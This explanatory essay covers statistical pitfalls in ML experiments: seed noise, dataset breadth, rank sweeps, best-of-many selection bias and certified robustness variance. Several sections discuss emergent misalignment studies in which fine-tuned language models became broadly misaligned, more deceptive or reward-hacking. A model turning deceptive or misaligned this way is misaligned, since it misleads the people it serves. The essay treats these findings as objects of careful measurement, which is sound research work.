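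| Neighbors in the ranking | Difference in average shift | Largest σ at which it is significant |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B | 0.259 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B | 0.070 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B | 0.016 | 0.02 |

Nobody has measured σ for EMERGE. In Jose and Stastny's reward-hacking experiment, five runs of one recipe scored from 0.25 to 0.36 on overall misalignment, which suggests a σ of about 0.05. If EMERGE is similar, Ministral's first place is safe and Llama's second place is probably right, but the order of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B is uncertain, even though their intervals don't overlap, which is the benchmark's criterion for a difference.

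### Breadth or repetition

The researchers say they used one seed because of limited compute. With the same 104 runs, they could have trained the eight models on four datasets, using three seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, and had eight runs left over.

Whether that would have been better depends on the claim. Suppose a team has twelve runs to estimate the average effect of a kind of training data on one model. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect from one dataset to another. Then

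variance with one run on each of 12 datasets = τ²/12 + σ²/12

variance with three runs on each of 4 datasets = τ²/4 + σ²/12

The σ terms are equal because both designs have twelve runs, but the τ term is three times as large with four datasets as with twelve. If τ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the standard error is 0.065 with twelve datasets and 0.104 with four. For a claim about this kind of data in general, new datasets are always at least as good as new seeds if both require the same resources.

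Testing many models on many datasets doesn't help with claims about one model and one dataset if each pair is run only once. If Llama reacts unusually strongly to one dataset, that could be a real interaction or an unusual run, and a single run can't show which. The table does give a rough ceiling for σ. Subtracting each model's average and each dataset's average leaves noise and interaction combined, so the spread of what remains will usually be larger than σ. It may be much larger, as Sengupta found when a similar method gave nearly six times the true noise.

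A consistent direction across many settings is also evidence of an effect, because training noise does not systematically push separate runs the same way. Deception increased in all eight models, which would happen once in 256 tries if each model's direction were random. The increase for Qwen3.8-27B was only 0.005, but the other seven were all above 0.33.

The main weakness of relying on many different runs is that anything they share could bias them all in the same direction. All 104 runs used the same adapter settings, test items and judges. The controls used them too and barely changed, which rules out many shared errors that would create an effect, but not shared errors that would hide one.

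Qwen3.8-27B may be such a case. It had thirteen clean runs, with an average shift of 0.001 and almost no change on any dataset. But only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and in the other 48, the adapter did not modify the mechanism that combines information between tokens. The researchers suggest that this may have limited the effect of training. If so, thirteen more seeds would also have come out clean. An adapter that also modifies this mechanism would better test whether the model resists emergent misalignment.

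### A sweep over adapter ranks

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested an explanation of emergent misalignment by training models with adapters of many sizes (ranks). The explanation was that a small adapter has too little room to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a malicious persona already present in the model. A tiny adapter would learn almost nothing, and a large one could learn the skill itself, so misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks.

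Cundy trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds at each rank. The loss on new insecure code fell steadily as rank increased. On average, misalignment rose until a rank of about 50 and then fell, as predicted.

Three seeds per rank is a small sample, but if misalignment changes smoothly with rank, neighboring ranks partly replicate each other. Ranks 32, 48 and 64, for example, give nine models near the peak. The claim that misalignment rises and then falls is better supported than the claim that it peaks at a particular rank, because the first draws on all 54 models and the second depends on which of 18 noisy averages happened to be highest.

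A sweep can't test anything it holds constant, which here includes the base model, the dataset and the questions. The misalignment rate was only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions, which asked the model for a wish and for a way to make money quickly. Some other questions showed different patterns. Cundy also tried a dataset of "evil numbers" and saw no emergent misalignment, so the sweep covers only insecure code.

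A single run also can't separate the effect of the chosen setting from the effect of anything that changes along with it. To save memory, Cundy stored the model's weights in a 4-bit format at ranks above 192, which affected 15 of the 54 models. Part of the fall in misaligned answers at high ranks could come from that format, and part could come from the scoring, which counts an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent. Models with lower loss more often answered in code, which the judge tended to rate as incoherent, so the scoring may have excluded more of their answers. Training a few rank-48 models in the 4-bit format would test the format's effect much better than running extra seeds at every rank.

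Sweeps with a single seed are riskier, because a short trend can easily appear by chance. Three unrelated numbers will be in descending order one time in six. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, the error rate with the original seed fell from 4.9% to 3.9% to 3.5% over three dataset sizes, but the trend disappeared with new seeds.

### Picking the best run

All these calculations assume that the researcher reports a run regardless of its result. If the researcher trains several and reports the best, the reported result is too high on average, even when every run is genuine.

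With two runs the size of this bias is easy to work out. For scores that follow a bell curve, two runs differ by 1.13σ on average. The better one lies half that distance above their midpoint, so its expected score is 0.56σ above the recipe's true mean. The bias grows with the number of runs:

| Runs tried | Expected best, above the true mean | Expected best if the mean is 20% and σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
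| 1 | 0 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 22.8% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 24.2% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 25.8% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 27.7% |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 29.3% |

The competition entry's 3.5% error rate was the lowest of sixteen runs over four dataset sizes. The sixteen error rates had a mean of about 4.0% and a standard deviation of about 0.34 points. The expected best of sixteen is 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, or about 3.4%, so luck alone is enough to explain the 3.5% result. Three new runs with the same number of training examples as the best run averaged 4.1%. The best-of-many scores that Dodge and colleagues reported for BERT have the same problem.

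Applying the same selection rule to both arms doesn't always remove the bias. Suppose the treated and control recipes have the same true mean, but σ is 8 points in the treated arm and 2 in the control arm. The best of five runs will be about 9.3 points above the mean in the treated arm and 2.3 in the control arm, a gap of 7 points due only to the difference in σ.

Choosing among a run's checkpoints has a similar effect to choosing among runs. Neighboring checkpoints resemble each other, so picking the best of twenty checkpoints inflates the result less than picking the best of twenty runs. But a comparison is still biased if the team picks the most misaligned checkpoint in one arm and the last checkpoint in the other. The team can avoid this by fixing the stopping rule before looking at the results.

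Selective reporting is easiest with transcripts, because there are so many of them. If a model gives a shocking answer once in 500 tries, a team that samples 2,000 answers has a 98% chance of finding at least one to publish. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with 1970s research on ape language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had counted how often she made meaningless combinations of signs. Summerfield and colleagues recommend publishing striking examples together with how often the behavior occurred and under what conditions.

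### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

Choosing a good run is reasonable if the goal is to pick a model to use and the run's advantage lasts. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested whether such an advantage lasts for certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no change to an image's pixels below a given size can alter a classifier's answer. They trained ten small classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten on photographs of Mars that may show frost, changing only the seed. Then they tried to certify each classifier on 100 test images.

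The digit classifiers were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. But at one size of pixel change, the share of images that Le and Cao could certify averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the Mars classifiers, the standard deviation of this share was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five sizes of change and 11.8 points at the sixth.

Jordan's split-half check tested whether seeds that did well on one half of the 100 images also did well on the other half. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 for digits at every size of change, but ranged from 0.311 to 0.834 for Mars.

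The correlation gives the share of a lucky seed's advantage that should carry over to new images. The best of ten classifiers on one half is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On the other half, it should be 1.49 above the mean if the correlation is 0.966, but only 0.48 if it is 0.311. With ten classifiers, a correlation of 0.311 has a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79, so most of the differences among the Mars figures may be noise, but the difference between digits and Mars is too large to be noise.

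Le and Cao doubt that more test images would reduce this variation much. They are right about digits, where nearly all the variation comes from lasting differences between the classifiers. For Mars at the lowest correlation, the standard formula for split tests, 2r/(1 + r), implies that such differences account for only about 47% of the variance on all 100 images, so a much larger test would cut the standard deviation from 5.9 points to about 4.

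Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers that reported improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points, none with a confidence interval, and concluded that gains of this size are unconvincing. The missing intervals are a problem, but the comparison is rough. Le and Cao used ordinary training, while several of the surveyed papers train specifically for robustness, which may change how much runs vary. For Mars, they also compared the gains with the largest of their six standard deviations, again picking the extreme.

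One defense of choosing the best seed is that a certificate covers a specific model, so it doesn't matter how many others the team discarded. Le and Cao reply that this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test data. A proof about a particular image does stay true however the team chose the model, but the share of images certified is also a prediction about new images, and selection inflates it. A team that wants to deploy its best model should therefore test it again on new images. That test can't show what the training method usually produces, so the team has to train new models if it wants to credit the method.
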